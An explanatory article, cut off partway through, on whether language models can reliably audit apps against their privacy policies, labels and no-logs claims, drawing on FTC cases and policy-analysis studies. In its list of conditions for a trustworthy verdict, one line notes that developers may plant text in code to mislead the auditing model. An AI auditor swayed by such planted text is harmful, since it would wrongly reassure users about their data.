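# Can AI systems reliably audit whether software behaves as its stated policies claim?

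## What it means for software to behave as stated

Companies that make apps and online services publish statements about what personal data their software collects, where it sends the data, and how long it keeps it. Users and regulators mostly take these statements on trust, because checking one means examining the software, which takes skill and time. Language models can read both legal prose and program code, so researchers have begun using them to check the statements. Whether the results can be trusted depends partly on the model and at least as much on other factors, such as whether the program being checked is the same one that people have on their phones.

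### Policies, labels and no-logs claims

A privacy policy is a document, usually on a company's website, that describes what personal data the company collects, why, and with whom it shares that data. Lawyers write some policies, and others come from templates and online questionnaires. In *SoK*, a review of 290 papers on privacy documents, Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026) report average policy lengths of 1,522 to 3,057 words, depending on the study, and list vagueness among the most common complaints.

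A privacy label is a short, standardised summary, on an app's store page, of the kinds of data the app handles. The developer fills in a form, and the store turns the answers into the label. Apple announced its version in June 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, count 14 categories in Google's form, such as location, contacts and web browsing, divided into 38 types of data.

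The two stores' forms define "collect" differently. For Google, it means transmitting data off the user's device. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* adds the condition that the developer or a partner can access the data for longer than it takes to answer the request. So if an app sends a user's location to a server that returns a forecast and then discards the location, the developer need not declare it to Apple. The developer must declare it to Google, but Google leaves it off the public label.

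A no-logs claim is a service's statement that it keeps no record of its users' activity. These claims usually come from virtual private network (VPN) companies. A VPN sends a customer's internet traffic through the company's servers, so the company can record every site the customer visits, and the promise not to do so is much of what it sells. The company writes the claim itself, often as a line of advertising with some detail in the privacy policy, and no app store provides a form that defines the terms.

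Neither of the big app stores vouches for the accuracy of its privacy labels. Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store and the choices you have* describes the information as "self-reported by the developer". Apple makes developers responsible for keeping their answers accurate, including answers about other firms' code in their apps. According to PhoneArena's *Some iOS app developers appear to be posting misleading App Privacy Labels*, early labels carried a notice that Apple had not verified the information, though a spokeswoman told the Washington Post that Apple ran routine audits.

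Google tells developers that its review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of their declarations. It says it may act when it learns of a discrepancy. Developers can also pay an outside laboratory for a security review and display a badge if they pass, but Google warns that this review may not cover the accuracy of their declarations either.

Google's stated reason is that only the developer has all the information. This is a fair point about some claims, because Google's definition of sharing includes transfers from the developer's server to someone else's server, which a store reviewer cannot see. The reason is weaker for data sent directly from the phone to an advertising company, because anyone with the app and the right equipment can record those transfers.

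### Why a false statement matters in law

In the United States, a false privacy statement can be unlawful even if no statute regulates the underlying data practice. Section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and misrepresenting a material fact counts as deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, uses this rule to hold companies to their own policies.

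In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. According to the agency's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the head of Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 to ask for large sets of user photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid's owner gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, with demographic and location data, and set no restrictions on their use.

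OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share data with service providers, business partners, sister companies and authorities with a legal demand. It could share data with anyone else only after telling users and letting them opt out. The FTC alleged that OkCupid shared data with Clarifai, which fit none of the permitted categories, without telling users. The FTC announced that the settlement permanently bars both companies from misrepresenting what they do with personal data. They neither admit nor deny the allegations, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*.

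Executives arranged the transfer after an email, so a researcher with a full copy of the app's code and a perfect record of its traffic would probably have found nothing wrong. The FTC got its information by going to court to enforce a formal demand.

In its next case, filed in July 2026, the FTC alleged that the telehealth company Hims & Hers had shared customers' health information with advertising platforms, including Meta and Snap, despite promising privacy. Five more states joined the case in November, and it is undecided (FTC, 2026). The alleged sharing took two routes. Trackers on the company's website automatically reported visitors' activity, and an outsider could have recorded those reports from an ordinary browser. The company also sent the platforms lists of customers from its internal systems, where an outsider's browser would not have recorded the transfer.

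Such cases are rare. At the time of the suit, *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counted the OkCupid settlement as the only other new Section 5 privacy case in the period it reviewed. Because the regulator brings so few cases and the stores don't check systematically, most statements go untested, which makes cheap automated checking attractive.

### An app that passes one test and fails another

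Conformance is agreement between what software does and a claim, meaning one checkable statement taken from a policy, label or specification. It differs from document consistency, which is agreement between the documents themselves. Suppose the privacy policy and label of a weather app called Drizzle both state that the app does not share location with third parties. The documents are consistent, but a recording of the app's traffic shows that it sends the user's coordinates to an advertising network every morning, for the network's own use. The claim is false, so Drizzle fails on conformance, and comparing the policy with the label would not have revealed the failure.

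Now suppose the company corrects the policy and label but leaves the app alone. Both now state that Drizzle sends precise location to advertisers, which it does, so the app conforms. But if the law where it operates requires the user's consent for this and the app never asks for it, the company is still breaking the law, despite the accurate description. One study in Pan and colleagues' review found 24,838 Android apps that sent out personal data without the explicit consent that European law requires.

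The three tests overlap in practice, since a failure of conformance may itself be unlawful deception. That may be why researchers use the terms loosely. Pan and colleagues found papers using "compliance", "consistency", "mismatch" and "violation" interchangeably. They count 62 works that compare software with policies, most of them about mobile apps, especially on Android, where the tools for taking programs apart are mature. A paper that compares two documents by the same developer can be sound and useful but contain no evidence about the software.

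### How a checker looks, and how it goes wrong

Static analysis, one of two methods for gathering evidence about software, means examining a program's code without running it. An analyst unpacks the Drizzle app, finds the instruction that reads the phone's coordinates, and follows that value through the program to see whether any path ends in an instruction that sends data over the network. This method covers parts of the program that users seldom reach, but it also finds paths that no real run takes and misses whatever the app downloads after installation.

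Dynamic analysis means running the program and recording what it does. The analyst installs Drizzle on a test phone, routes its traffic through a machine that can decrypt and store it, and taps through the screens. A recorded transmission of someone's coordinates is strong evidence that the app sent them, but the recording covers only the sessions that were run, with the settings and location used in them. Many studies combine the two methods. Neither method traces the data flow, which is the path data take from source to recipient, past the company's own server.

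An AI auditor is a language model, usually with tools for reading files or running software, that judges whether software does what its policy says. For Drizzle, it would have to read the policy and decide what "third party" covers. Then it would search the code or the traffic for location data, work out which company owns the receiving address, and decide whether the flow contradicts the claim. Earlier systems relied on hand-built dictionaries of data types and companies for much of this. A language model is more flexible, but it can make mistakes at any step.

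An audit can reach the wrong verdict in two ways. A false acceptance is a verdict that software follows its stated policies when it does not, which harms users by wrongly reassuring them. A false rejection is a verdict that software violates its stated policies when it actually follows them, which harms a developer who described the software truthfully.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed violations from false accusations. Suppose 100 of a store's 1,000 apps violate a particular claim, and an auditor misjudges 10% of the violating apps and 10% of the compliant ones. It catches 90 violators and misses 10, but it also wrongly accuses 90 compliant apps, so half of its 180 accusations are wrong even though its accuracy is 90%. An auditor can also decline to give a verdict, which is often the right answer when the claim is about what happens on a company's servers and the auditor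 has only the app.

### "Does" and "never does"

How much evidence a verdict needs depends on whether the policy says that something happens or that it never happens. An auditor can confirm "Drizzle collects your email address" by recording one transmission of the address. For "Drizzle never shares your location," one recorded transmission of the location to another party would refute the claim, but no number of sessions without one can confirm it.

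Test sessions that show no leak are still some evidence that an app doesn't leak. If an app leaks location in a fraction *p* of its sessions, independently each time, the chance that *n* test sessions all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one session in a hundred leaks, 100 test sessions will all look clean 37% of the time, and a tester needs 299 to get that chance below 5%. This assumes that leaks occur at random. If an app leaks only in one country, or only after a month's use, sessions run elsewhere or earlier will miss the leak, however many there are. Static analysis can sometimes provide stronger evidence by showing that the code contains no path from the location data to the network, but the result holds only for the code the analyst had.

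Most of the claims people care about are negative, meaning that they rule out some behavior. A no-logs claim is the plainest example. Other claims are worded positively but still rule something out. "We encrypt all data in transit" means that no data ever leave unencrypted, and "we delete your data on request" means that no copy remains on any machine. Apple's privacy labels contain both positive and negative claims. Apple asks developers to declare everything an app collects in any version, free or paid, and in any region. An entry on the label therefore means that the app collects that type of data in at least one version or region, and a test session in which it doesn't do so can't disprove the entry. If a type of data is missing from the label, the claim is that no version collects it in any region, apart from the store's exemptions.

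### Six conditions for a trustworthy verdict

It takes much less evidence to show that software violates its policy than to show that it complies. If a recording shows Drizzle's current version sending coordinates to an advertiser, it hardly matters who made the recording or why. But any one of six weaknesses can make a finding of compliance worthless.

1. The claim has to be checkable. "We may share information with trusted partners" rules out almost nothing. Even a crisp claim can turn on facts outside the software: Google does not count it as sharing when data go to a "service provider" that acts on the developer's instructions, and network traffic does not reveal whose instructions the recipient follows.

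2. The behaviour has to be visible to the auditor. The Hims trackers, as alleged, would pass this test, and the OkCupid photo transfer would fail it.

3. The judgement has to be correct: given a clear claim and sufficient evidence, the auditor must reach the right verdict, with known rates for both errors. Of the six, this one depends most on the quality of the language model.

4. The verdict has to apply to the software in use. Developers update apps, and a company can change its server code without anyone outside noticing. The claim can move as well, since Apple lets developers change their label answers at any time without submitting a new version of the app.

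5. The verdict has to survive gaming. A developer who knows how the audit works can write software that behaves well only under test, or plant text in the code to mislead the model that reads it.

6. The auditor has to be independent. Accounting firms that review no-logs claims work under professional standards partly for this reason. The laboratories behind Google's optional security badge do their reviews on the developer's behalf and at the developer's expense, and an AI auditor can have the same sort of tie if the company under audit picks the model, writes its instructions or chooses which files it sees.

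## Turning policy text into claims that can be checked

An auditor first has to break a policy into separate claims, each precise enough that a recording or a piece of code could disprove it, because legal prose can't be compared directly with a log of network traffic. If a claim misstates the policy, even a flawless analysis of the software will test something the company never promised.

### From a sentence to a claim

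*PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) describes a program of the same name that reduces each sentence about collecting or sharing data to four parts: an actor, an action, a data object, and the entity that receives the data. "We share personal information with advertisers" becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers). A sentence about collection with no outside recipient needs only the actor, the action (collect or not collect), and the data object.

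Negation in policy text is hard to interpret correctly. "We share personal information except your email address with advertisers" contains two claims, one that the company shares personal information and one that it does not share email addresses. Earlier programs searched for word pairs such as "not share" and would miss the second claim. This error is especially bad for an audit because it can turn a promise not to share data into a statement that the company shares it. Andow and colleagues estimated that cruder handling of negation could lead to wrong conclusions about 28.2% of policies.

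Many promises also depend on purpose. Two weather apps may both "collect location", but one uses it to fetch a forecast and the other to sell advertising. PurPliance, a later system (Bui et al., 2021), adds the purpose to the claim. Of the contradictions it reported, 95% were real (its precision), compared with 19% for an earlier method. It found 50% of the real contradictions (its recall), compared with 10% for the earlier method.

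Adding the purpose of data use makes a claim more faithful to the policy text but harder to check. A recording of network traffic can show coordinates going to an advertising company, but not what the company does with them.

### Matching broad terms to narrow ones

Policies tend to use broad terms such as "personal information", while a traffic recording contains an email address or a device number. To connect the two, a checker needs an ontology, a map of which terms are kinds of which others. PolicyLint builds its ontology from the policies. It uses phrases like "demographic information, such as your age and gender" to classify age and gender as kinds of demographic information. It starts with a few seed terms, adds every term linked to them, and repeats until it finds no new terms.

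Broad denials and broad admissions imply different things about specific kinds of data. A company that says it does not collect personal information has denied collecting every kind, including email addresses, so observing it collect one email address is enough to refute the claim. If the company instead says it does collect personal information, it has disclosed that it might collect email addresses but has not asserted that it does.

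PolicyLint, a tool by Andow and colleagues, uses the same logic to find conflicts within a single policy. One recipe app's policy said "We do not collect personally identifiable information from our users" but later said the company may collect the user's email address. Andow and colleagues call this combination of a broad denial and a narrower admission a logical contradiction. They call the reverse, a broad admission with a narrower denial, a narrowing definition, which is often harmless to a human reader but can cause a program to misinterpret the policy. PolicyLint flagged logical contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 app policies, and at least one of the two kinds of conflict in 17.7%. Its developers described these as candidates for a person to check, and they reviewed 510 by hand.

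People can disagree about the definitions in an ontology (a map of terms and how they relate). Some companies describe an IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet) as non-personal information, while California's privacy law treats it as personal. An auditor that learns its vocabulary from companies' own policies may adopt those definitions, so the choice of ontology can affect its findings.

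Once the terms match, the checker can compare a recorded data flow with the policy's claims. Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, extended the approach to this comparison with a tool called PoliCheck. Suppose Drizzle, the imaginary weather app, sends users' email addresses to an analytics firm. There are three ways its policy can fail to disclose this properly:

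- The disclosure is omitted if no statement in the policy covers the flow.
- It is incorrect if the policy denies the flow, for instance with "we never share your contact details".
- It is ambiguous if one statement covers the flow and another denies it.

Only an incorrect disclosure is plainly a false claim. If a company presents its list of practices as complete, as it does on a privacy label, software with an unlisted practice does not conform to that list. If a policy lists only a few practices "for example", omitting one may be a legal failing, but it does not make any sentence in the policy untrue.

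### One vague sentence, several claims

Suppose Drizzle still sends coordinates to an advertising network every morning, for the network's own use, but its policy contains only the sentence "We may share information with partners". The actor and the action are clear. An auditor could fill in the other parts of the claim in several ways, and the verdict depends on that choice.

| What "information" covers | Who the "partners" are | Drizzle's transfer is then |
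|---|---|---|
| Any data about users | Any company with a contract with Drizzle | Disclosed, in broad terms |
| Any data about users | Only suppliers that act on Drizzle's instructions | Omitted |
| Only statistics that identify nobody | Any company with a contract with Drizzle | Omitted |

If the policy also said "we do not give your location to advertisers", the disclosure would be ambiguous on the first reading and incorrect on the other two. The word "may" can also mean either that the company shares data in some cases or that it shares nothing today but keeps the right to start. Under the second meaning, no observation of the app could prove the sentence false.

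Such wording still has limits. In the OkCupid case, the FTC alleged that "business partners" did not cover Clarifai. A language model filling in the parts of a claim can choose one row of the table without indicating that the others exist. The person reading the verdict then mistakes the model's guess about the wording for a fact about the software.

### How well language models read policies

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, July 2026) compared two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six older tools on the privacy policies of ten of the most popular free apps on Google Play, including ChatGPT, TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu. Each model ran once with a prompt that only named the task and once with a detailed prompt that included definitions.

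PolicyLint flagged five contradictions, all in the clothing retailer Shein's policy, and none were real. The language models did better, but even the best combination, GPT-5.2 with the detailed prompt, was right about only 5 of the 19 contradictions it flagged, a precision of 26.3%. With the simple prompt, GPT-5.2 flagged 44, of which 4 were real. One false alarm concerned WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for European users and gives an American company as the address for privacy questions. These statements don't conflict, because one is about who provides the service and the other is about where to send questions.

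Two authors checked every flag by hand and counted borderline cases as false positives, so the true precision may be somewhat higher. However, some of the flags they accepted are debatable. For example, TikTok denies sharing personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which tracks people across different companies' services, but admits sharing information with service providers and business partners for purposes that include advertising. The two authors counted this as a contradiction, but TikTok could argue that both statements are true because the second refers to other kinds of advertising.

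The results were also unstable. Of the 18 distinct contradictions that the models correctly identified, 15 were found under only one combination of model and prompt. Moving the same instructions into a separate system message raised GPT-5.2's precision from 9.1% to 19.6% with the simple prompt but lowered it from 26.3% to 20.8% with the detailed prompt. An audit firm could get noticeably different findings from the same policy by rearranging its prompt.

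The models were much better at checking whether a required disclosure was present at all than at finding contradictions. One task was to check policies against Article 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 94% with the simple prompt, compared with 48% for the older tool AutoCompliance. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The difference between the tasks makes sense because one clear passage can show that a disclosure is present, while identifying a contradiction depends on the exact scope of two passages.

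The models rarely invented evidence. Between 92% and 98% of the sentences they quoted as evidence of a contradiction matched the policy, depending on the model and prompt, and most of the rest were shortened or merged. A person checking the output can therefore usually find the quoted passage quickly, but the quotations don't help them find passages the model never picked out.

### What a missed statement does to an audit

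To measure how much the models miss, Aryal and colleagues tested them on ten policies from OPP-115, a collection of 115 website policies that law and privacy experts labelled by hand in 2016. The labels mark which segments of a policy are about, for example, collection by the company itself or sharing with third parties. These ten policies were separate from the app policies. According to the paper's summary, the models averaged 81.8% precision and 70.9% recall for first-party collection, and 91.4% precision and 70.8% recall for third-party sharing.

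Those averages do not quite match the detailed results in the same paper. Across the four combinations of model and prompt, the results average 72.9% precision and 68.8% recall for first-party collection, and 88.5% precision and 75.2% recall for third-party sharing. By either set of figures, the models missed between a quarter and a third of what the experts had marked. They could miss more in unseen policies, since OPP-115 has been public for a decade and the models may have been trained on its labels.

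Missing about three statements in ten is a serious fault in an auditor. Suppose Drizzle's policy contains ten statements about sharing, and a model finds each with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The model will find all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7^10).

The harm from missing a policy statement depends on what the statement says. If the auditor misses an admission, such as "we send device numbers to advertising networks", it will find the data flow but no statement covering it, and will wrongly accuse an honest developer (a false rejection). If it misses a denial, such as "we never share your location", it will not test for location sharing, so a company that breaks the promise will pass (a false acceptance). When each denial appears only once, a model that misses 30% of them can catch at most 70% of the broken ones, however well it analyzes the software. The same errors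 affect studies that use extracted policy statements to judge privacy labels.

Running a second model and keeping everything that either one finds would reduce the share of statements missed. If the two models missed statements independently, that share would fall from 30% to 9%, but models trained on similar text probably overlook many of the same sentences. AudAgent, a monitoring tool for AI agents, instead has several models vote on how to read a policy. This removes mistakes that only one model makes, but it can also remove correct findings. In the contradiction test, requiring two combinations to agree would have discarded 15 of the 18 real contradictions.

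### Finding the exact words

To turn a labelled paragraph into a claim that can be checked, an auditor needs the exact words, because the difference between "your location" and "your approximate location" can decide the verdict. In *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies*, Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025) identified 21 things that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to disclose, such as who receives the data and how long the company keeps it. They then asked eight language models to mark the words in 200 Android app policies that disclosed each one, and to note whether the words affirmed or denied the practice.

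OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.729 for recognising which requirements a passage addressed and 0.589 for marking the right words. Two stretches of text counted as a match if the average of their scores for shared words and similar meaning was above a set threshold. Accuracy varied widely with the type of disclosure. GPT-4o scored 0.86 on the company's contact details, but the best score by any model was 0.387 on how long the company keeps data and 0.413 on where the data came from. The weakest result, on retention periods, matters to an auditor because claims about deletion depend on them.

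When asked to review their own work, the models mostly marked more text, which generally raised recall and lowered precision. The models' scores may be too high, because the six experts who produced the answer key corrected a model's annotations instead of starting from a blank page, and people tend to overlook what a draft leaves out. Even with the draft, a reviewer needed about 15 minutes per policy.

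GPT-4o is now an old model. The published version of the study, by Cory, Rieder and colleagues (2026), covers seven models and splits the task into smaller steps, first sorting passages by topic and then retrieving relevant examples. It reports that these changes significantly improved accuracy, particularly for requirements that companies express in a regular form.

Yuan, Matyunin and colleagues (2026), in *LADFA*, used a system to extract whole data flows from the policies of ten connected-car apps, keeping the data type, recipient and purpose together. Three of the co-authors rated its output, and the average was between 6 and 7 out of 7 on most tasks. These scores are encouraging about the flows the system extracted, but they are weaker evidence about the flows it missed, and the raters were judging their own system.

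### When the experts disagree

All these scores rest on the assumption that the human labels are correct. But three people labelled each segment of OPP-115, and they often disagreed. Agreement on the two categories in Aryal and colleagues' test was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which two people agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). For example, two people who agree on 88% of cases, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.76.

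Aryal and colleagues compare the models' F1 scores with this figure and conclude that Gemini's labelling is equivalent to adding another human annotator. The comparison is shaky because F1 does not correct for chance agreement and the two numbers are on different scales. A fairer test would compute the same measure for every pair of annotators, whether two humans or a human and a model.

*Taking disagreements into consideration*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, examines where the OPP-115 annotators disagreed. For example, only some of them labelled the heading "Sharing Your Information with Other Companies" as being about first-party collection. The researchers then trained and tested simple text classifiers on different versions of the labels. When they kept only the labels on which all three annotators agreed, precision on third-party sharing rose from 0.85 to 0.91. A good part of an accuracy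 score can therefore come from leaving out the hard sentences. Requiring all three annotators to agree also leaves little to test on, with only 39 sentences about data retention out of 13,209 in the collection.

Law students reading whole policies also disagree. In *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels*, Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025) had at least two trained law students answer 64 questions about each of 149 companies' policies, including any documents the policies refer to. The students gave the same answer 79% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, averaged 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

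Carelessness was not the main cause of these disagreements. For ten weeks the researchers met with the students to find out why answers differed, rewrote confusing questions and corrected mistakes, but they kept the disagreements that came from the policies' wording. Students also agreed less often on answers they were less sure of, as one would expect if the text was ambiguous.

So on some questions "accurate" has no single meaning. If two competent readers agree 79% of the time, a model that matches one of them 79% of the time may be doing as well as the other. A much higher score might only mean that the model has learned one reader's habits. Better models will not remove this limit, because the uncertainty is in the text. But most of the disagreement was in 7 of the 64 questions, and on the rest, an answer that differs from the readers' is usually an error.

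### Can anyone audit a vague policy?

When experts cannot agree on what a policy promises, checking whether the software complies is pointless for some sentences. For example, if Drizzle's statement that it "may share information with partners" only reserves a right to share, no recording of the software's behavior can show whether the statement is true.

An auditor can check the software against each reasonable reading of the policy instead of choosing one. If the software conforms on every reading, the auditor reports conformance, and if it fails on every reading, the auditor reports a violation. If the results differ between readings, the auditor can report that the policy is too vague to decide the matter and name the words responsible. Drizzle's morning transfer to the advertising network would get this third verdict. If Drizzle instead sent the coordinates to a company it had no contract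 with, it would fail on every row of the table.

When Andow and colleagues contacted the parties responsible for contradictory policies, several corrected them. In Europe, vagueness about recipients may breach the GDPR's disclosure rules, for which fines can reach 4% of a company's annual turnover. However, finding such a breach doesn't establish whether the software follows its policy.

Answering "too vague to decide" rewards bad drafting. If two companies both share users' locations, the one whose policy says "we never share your location" is found in violation, while the one with a vaguer policy is not. If an auditor publishes only violations, the second company has the cleaner record. The results have to count vagueness against a company, or the audit will encourage more of it.

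It is also unclear how reliably models can spot vagueness. Aryal and colleagues asked them to flag terms that were missing from a standard vocabulary based on California's privacy law, or that a policy defined differently. Just over half of GPT-5.2's roughly 150 flags were correct under each prompt, and in Gemini's best result, about three-quarters of 64 were. But the test measured departure from that vocabulary more than vagueness, since the flags counted as correct included "payment service providers", which most readers would understand.

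Marotta-Wurgler and Stein's collection allows a better test because it records how the readers' answers were divided, so a model can be scored on whether it is uncertain where the readers disagreed. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the best did far better than random guessing overall. On some questions, though, certain models did worse than guessing, apparently because they answered "not applicable" or "does not disclose" far too often. An auditor that made this error would report that a policy didn't address something when the company had made a definite promise about it, and would never test that promise.

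## How accurate app privacy labels are

Researchers have tested privacy labels in two ways. Some compare an app's label with its privacy policy, which is practical for hundreds of thousands of apps. Others run the app and compare the data it sends with the label, which is slow but can show that the label is wrong. Published mismatch rates range from 5% to 97%, largely because the studies count different things.

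### Labels compared with policies

In August and September 2025, Khatun and Bello collected both the privacy label and the privacy policy for 6,051 apps from Google Play. They used a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to list the data that each policy said the company collected and shared. They then compared the label with the policy for each of Google's 14 categories of data. The two disagreed in 33% of the comparisons for collection and 31% of those for sharing.

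These are percentages of answers, not of apps. More than 90% of apps had at least one mismatch, but a single mismatch among an app's 14 answers is enough to count it, and that mismatch may be the model's error. If the model misread 5% of categories at random, about half of all apps would show at least one false mismatch (1 − 0.95^14 = 51%).

The agreement rates also overstate how well labels match policies. Most labels and policies don't mention calendars or audio files, and that counts as agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.31 for data collection and 0.16 for data sharing.

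In most mismatches, the label left out something that the policy disclosed. This happened in 26% of the sharing answers, while the policy left out something that the label disclosed in only 5%. The gap was widest for personal information. In 69.6% of apps, the policy disclosed sharing it but the label did not.

One of the researchers annotated 100 policies by hand to check the model's answers. Measured against those annotations, the model's F1 score was 92.2% for collection and 91.0% for sharing. A second person annotated 40 of the same policies and agreed with the first on 90% of the answers. The model is accurate enough to support an overall rate, but not to accuse a particular developer.

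The sharing figure is probably inflated, because many policies say something like "we may share your information" without specifying which information, and Khatun and Bello then counted everything the app collects as shared. For example, Drizzle's policy says "We may share information with partners", so the app would count as sharing its users' email addresses and crash reports as well as their location. If its label declared only the location, the other categories would count as mismatches.

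Such sentences appeared in 1,315 of the policies, or 21.7%. To estimate their effect, the researchers cut the sharing mismatch rate by 21.7%, to about 24%, without rerunning the comparison. This assumes that these apps have an average number of mismatches, but the rule would tend to give them more, so the real effect could be larger.

### Transfers that Google does not count as sharing

Google's rules cause some of the gap, because developers don't have to declare transfers to a "service provider" that acts only for them as sharing. If Drizzle stores its users' coordinates with a cloud-hosting firm, it can truthfully state on its label that it shares no data. If it sends the same coordinates to an advertising network that pools data from many apps to build profiles, it has to declare sharing. A careful privacy policy mentions both companies, so it can differ from a label that follows Google's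 rules.

An app's privacy label and its privacy policy can therefore look very different even when both are truthful. Khatun and Bello found that the label of ChatGPT's Android app listed only device identifiers as shared, while OpenAI's policy described giving personal data to hosting, analytics, security and customer-support firms. They accept that Google's rules allow this. In November 2025, a breach at Mixpanel, one of OpenAI's analytics suppliers, exposed the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI API customers. The breach did not affect ChatGPT users, but it illustrates the kind of data a service provider can hold.

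The video app MX Player is a harder case. Its policy describes partners, including Google Analytics and Facebook's advertising service, that support profiling and interest-based advertising. Its label can say "No data shared with third parties" only if all those partners are service providers, and under Google's guidance a partner that reuses the data across apps is not one. An auditor would therefore need to know what each partner does with the data, which usually means seeing its contract.

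### Policies that cover more than one app

*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to find the relevant paragraphs of each privacy policy and a language model to extract the data types and purposes. It reports mismatches between the policies and Google's labels for 53% of popular games and 61% of other popular apps. The study covers 7,770 games, but many share a policy, so it compared each of 3,400 policies with only the most downloaded game that uses it.

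On average, the policies mentioned 82% of the data types that the games' labels declared as collected, while the labels declared only 24% of the types that the policies mentioned. The 24% average is hard to reconcile with the headline finding that 47% of the label and policy pairs matched perfectly. Each perfect match would score 100%, so the average should be at least 47% unless the calculation left out many of those pairs.

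Shared policies explain part of the difference. The publisher Voodoo had one policy for 67 games, so the policy for a game that never uses location can still mention location because another game uses it. When Silva and colleagues pooled the labels of all the games under each policy, the share of the policy's data types that the labels covered rose by 9 percentage points for collection and 7 for sharing, but most of the gap remained. Automated reading is also not the only source of mismatches. Silva and colleagues cite a Mozilla Foundation study that checked 40 apps by hand and found significant discrepancies in nearly 40% of them.

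*The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) gives Google's Clock app as an example of an innocent mismatch between label and policy. The label says that the app collects no location data, while the policy says that Google may collect location, because the same policy covers Google Maps. The researchers therefore concentrated on the reverse case, in which the label declares something that the policy never mentions. Only 5% of the Android apps that declared collecting data had that problem at the top level of the label, while more than 55% had the kind of mismatch found in Clock.

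The result also depends on the level of detail. Of the labels that declared location sharing, 89% had no matching statement in the policy. Policies often use broader terms, so a label can be more informative than the policy.

The 97% figure comes from Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023), who ran a classifier over the privacy policies of 474,669 apps in Apple's store for *Honesty is the Best Policy*. Of these apps, 172,924 had the label "Data Not Collected", but only 4,359 of those (2.5%) had a policy that matched the label. The other policies appeared to disclose some data collection.

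A "Data Not Collected" label can still be accurate if the policy is mainly about the company's website. Ali and colleagues found that 65% of the policies resembled one of 15 templates, and that one restaurant-ordering company, ChowNow, accounted for 3,182 of the apps. Their classifier processed one paragraph at a time, so it could miss a qualification elsewhere in the policy. They say that neither the label nor the policy is a reliable record of what the app does.

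They also point out that companies have different incentives for privacy policies and labels. Leaving something out of a policy is a legal risk, so lawyers write broadly. Declaring sensitive data on a label may put off customers, so developers have a reason to declare little. Policies would disclose more than labels if the labels were too short or if the policies were too broad, and comparing the documents can't distinguish between these explanations.

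### The same app in two stores

Khandelwal and colleagues also compared Apple's and Google's labels for the same apps. Of the 165,000 apps they matched across the two stores, about 100,000 had a label in both. For 22% of those, the labels disagreed about whether the app collected any data. At least 60% had one or more differences in data types or purposes, although the paper's introduction gives 51.5%. For example, TikTok's Google Play label listed the collection of users' contact lists for advertising, but its Apple label did not mention contact lists.

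These contradictions have fewer innocent explanations than a mismatch between a label and a privacy policy, because both labels describe the same product in November 2022. But the Android and iPhone versions are separate programs and may contain different third-party code. When one label lists collected data and the other lists none, at least one is probably wrong, but the comparison does not show which. The data also date from only four months after Google's deadline for adding labels, when many developers were still revising theirs.

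### Checking a label against recorded traffic

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, built a system of that name to check iPhone apps' labels against what the apps send. They downloaded 366,685 apps from Apple's US store between October 2021 and April 2022. Lalaine could run about 600 apps a day, so testing them all would have taken about 20 months. The team instead sampled apps of two overlapping kinds:

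- apps whose code contained the names of iOS functions that return sensitive data, such as the phone's location or its advertising identifier
- apps whose label disagreed with their privacy policy, according to the older tool PurPliance.

Lalaine installed each app on an iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed. For three minutes, a program read the text on the screen, pressed buttons and filled in boxes. Lalaine then deleted the app. Of the 6,332 apps selected, 1,230 crashed or would not run under these conditions, leaving 5,102.

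While an app ran, Lalaine logged every call to a sensitive function, along with the value it returned, and recorded the app's decrypted network traffic. If a returned value also appeared in the traffic, the app had sent that piece of data. For example, the advertising identifier that the phone gave the TED app later appeared in the app's traffic. The identifier is a string of 32 random-looking characters, so a chance match is practically impossible.

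Some data, such as a name the user types in, do not come from a system function. To find such data, Lalaine searched the traffic for 197 field names, such as "blood_type". A matching name is weaker evidence, since the field can be empty or mean something other than its name suggests.

Apple's labels also state why an app collects each kind of data, which a recording does not directly show. Lalaine predicted the purpose with a classifier that used 13 clues, including who owned the receiving address and which company's code requested the data. The team trained and tested it on 2,958 transmissions from 259 apps by Apple and other well-known companies. Of 1,000 later predictions that were checked, 94.3% were correct. But the people who prepared the training data matched each transmission to a purpose on the app's own label, so the classifier may have learned any mistakes in those labels.

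Finally, Lalaine compared the data and purposes it had inferred with the label. The table applies its rules to Drizzle's use of location.

| Purposes on the label for location | Purposes inferred from the traffic | Lalaine's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Location is not on the label | Third-party advertising | Neglect disclosure |
| App functionality | Third-party advertising | Contrary disclosure |
| App functionality | App functionality and third-party advertising | Inadequate disclosure |
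| App functionality and third-party advertising | App functionality | No inconsistency |

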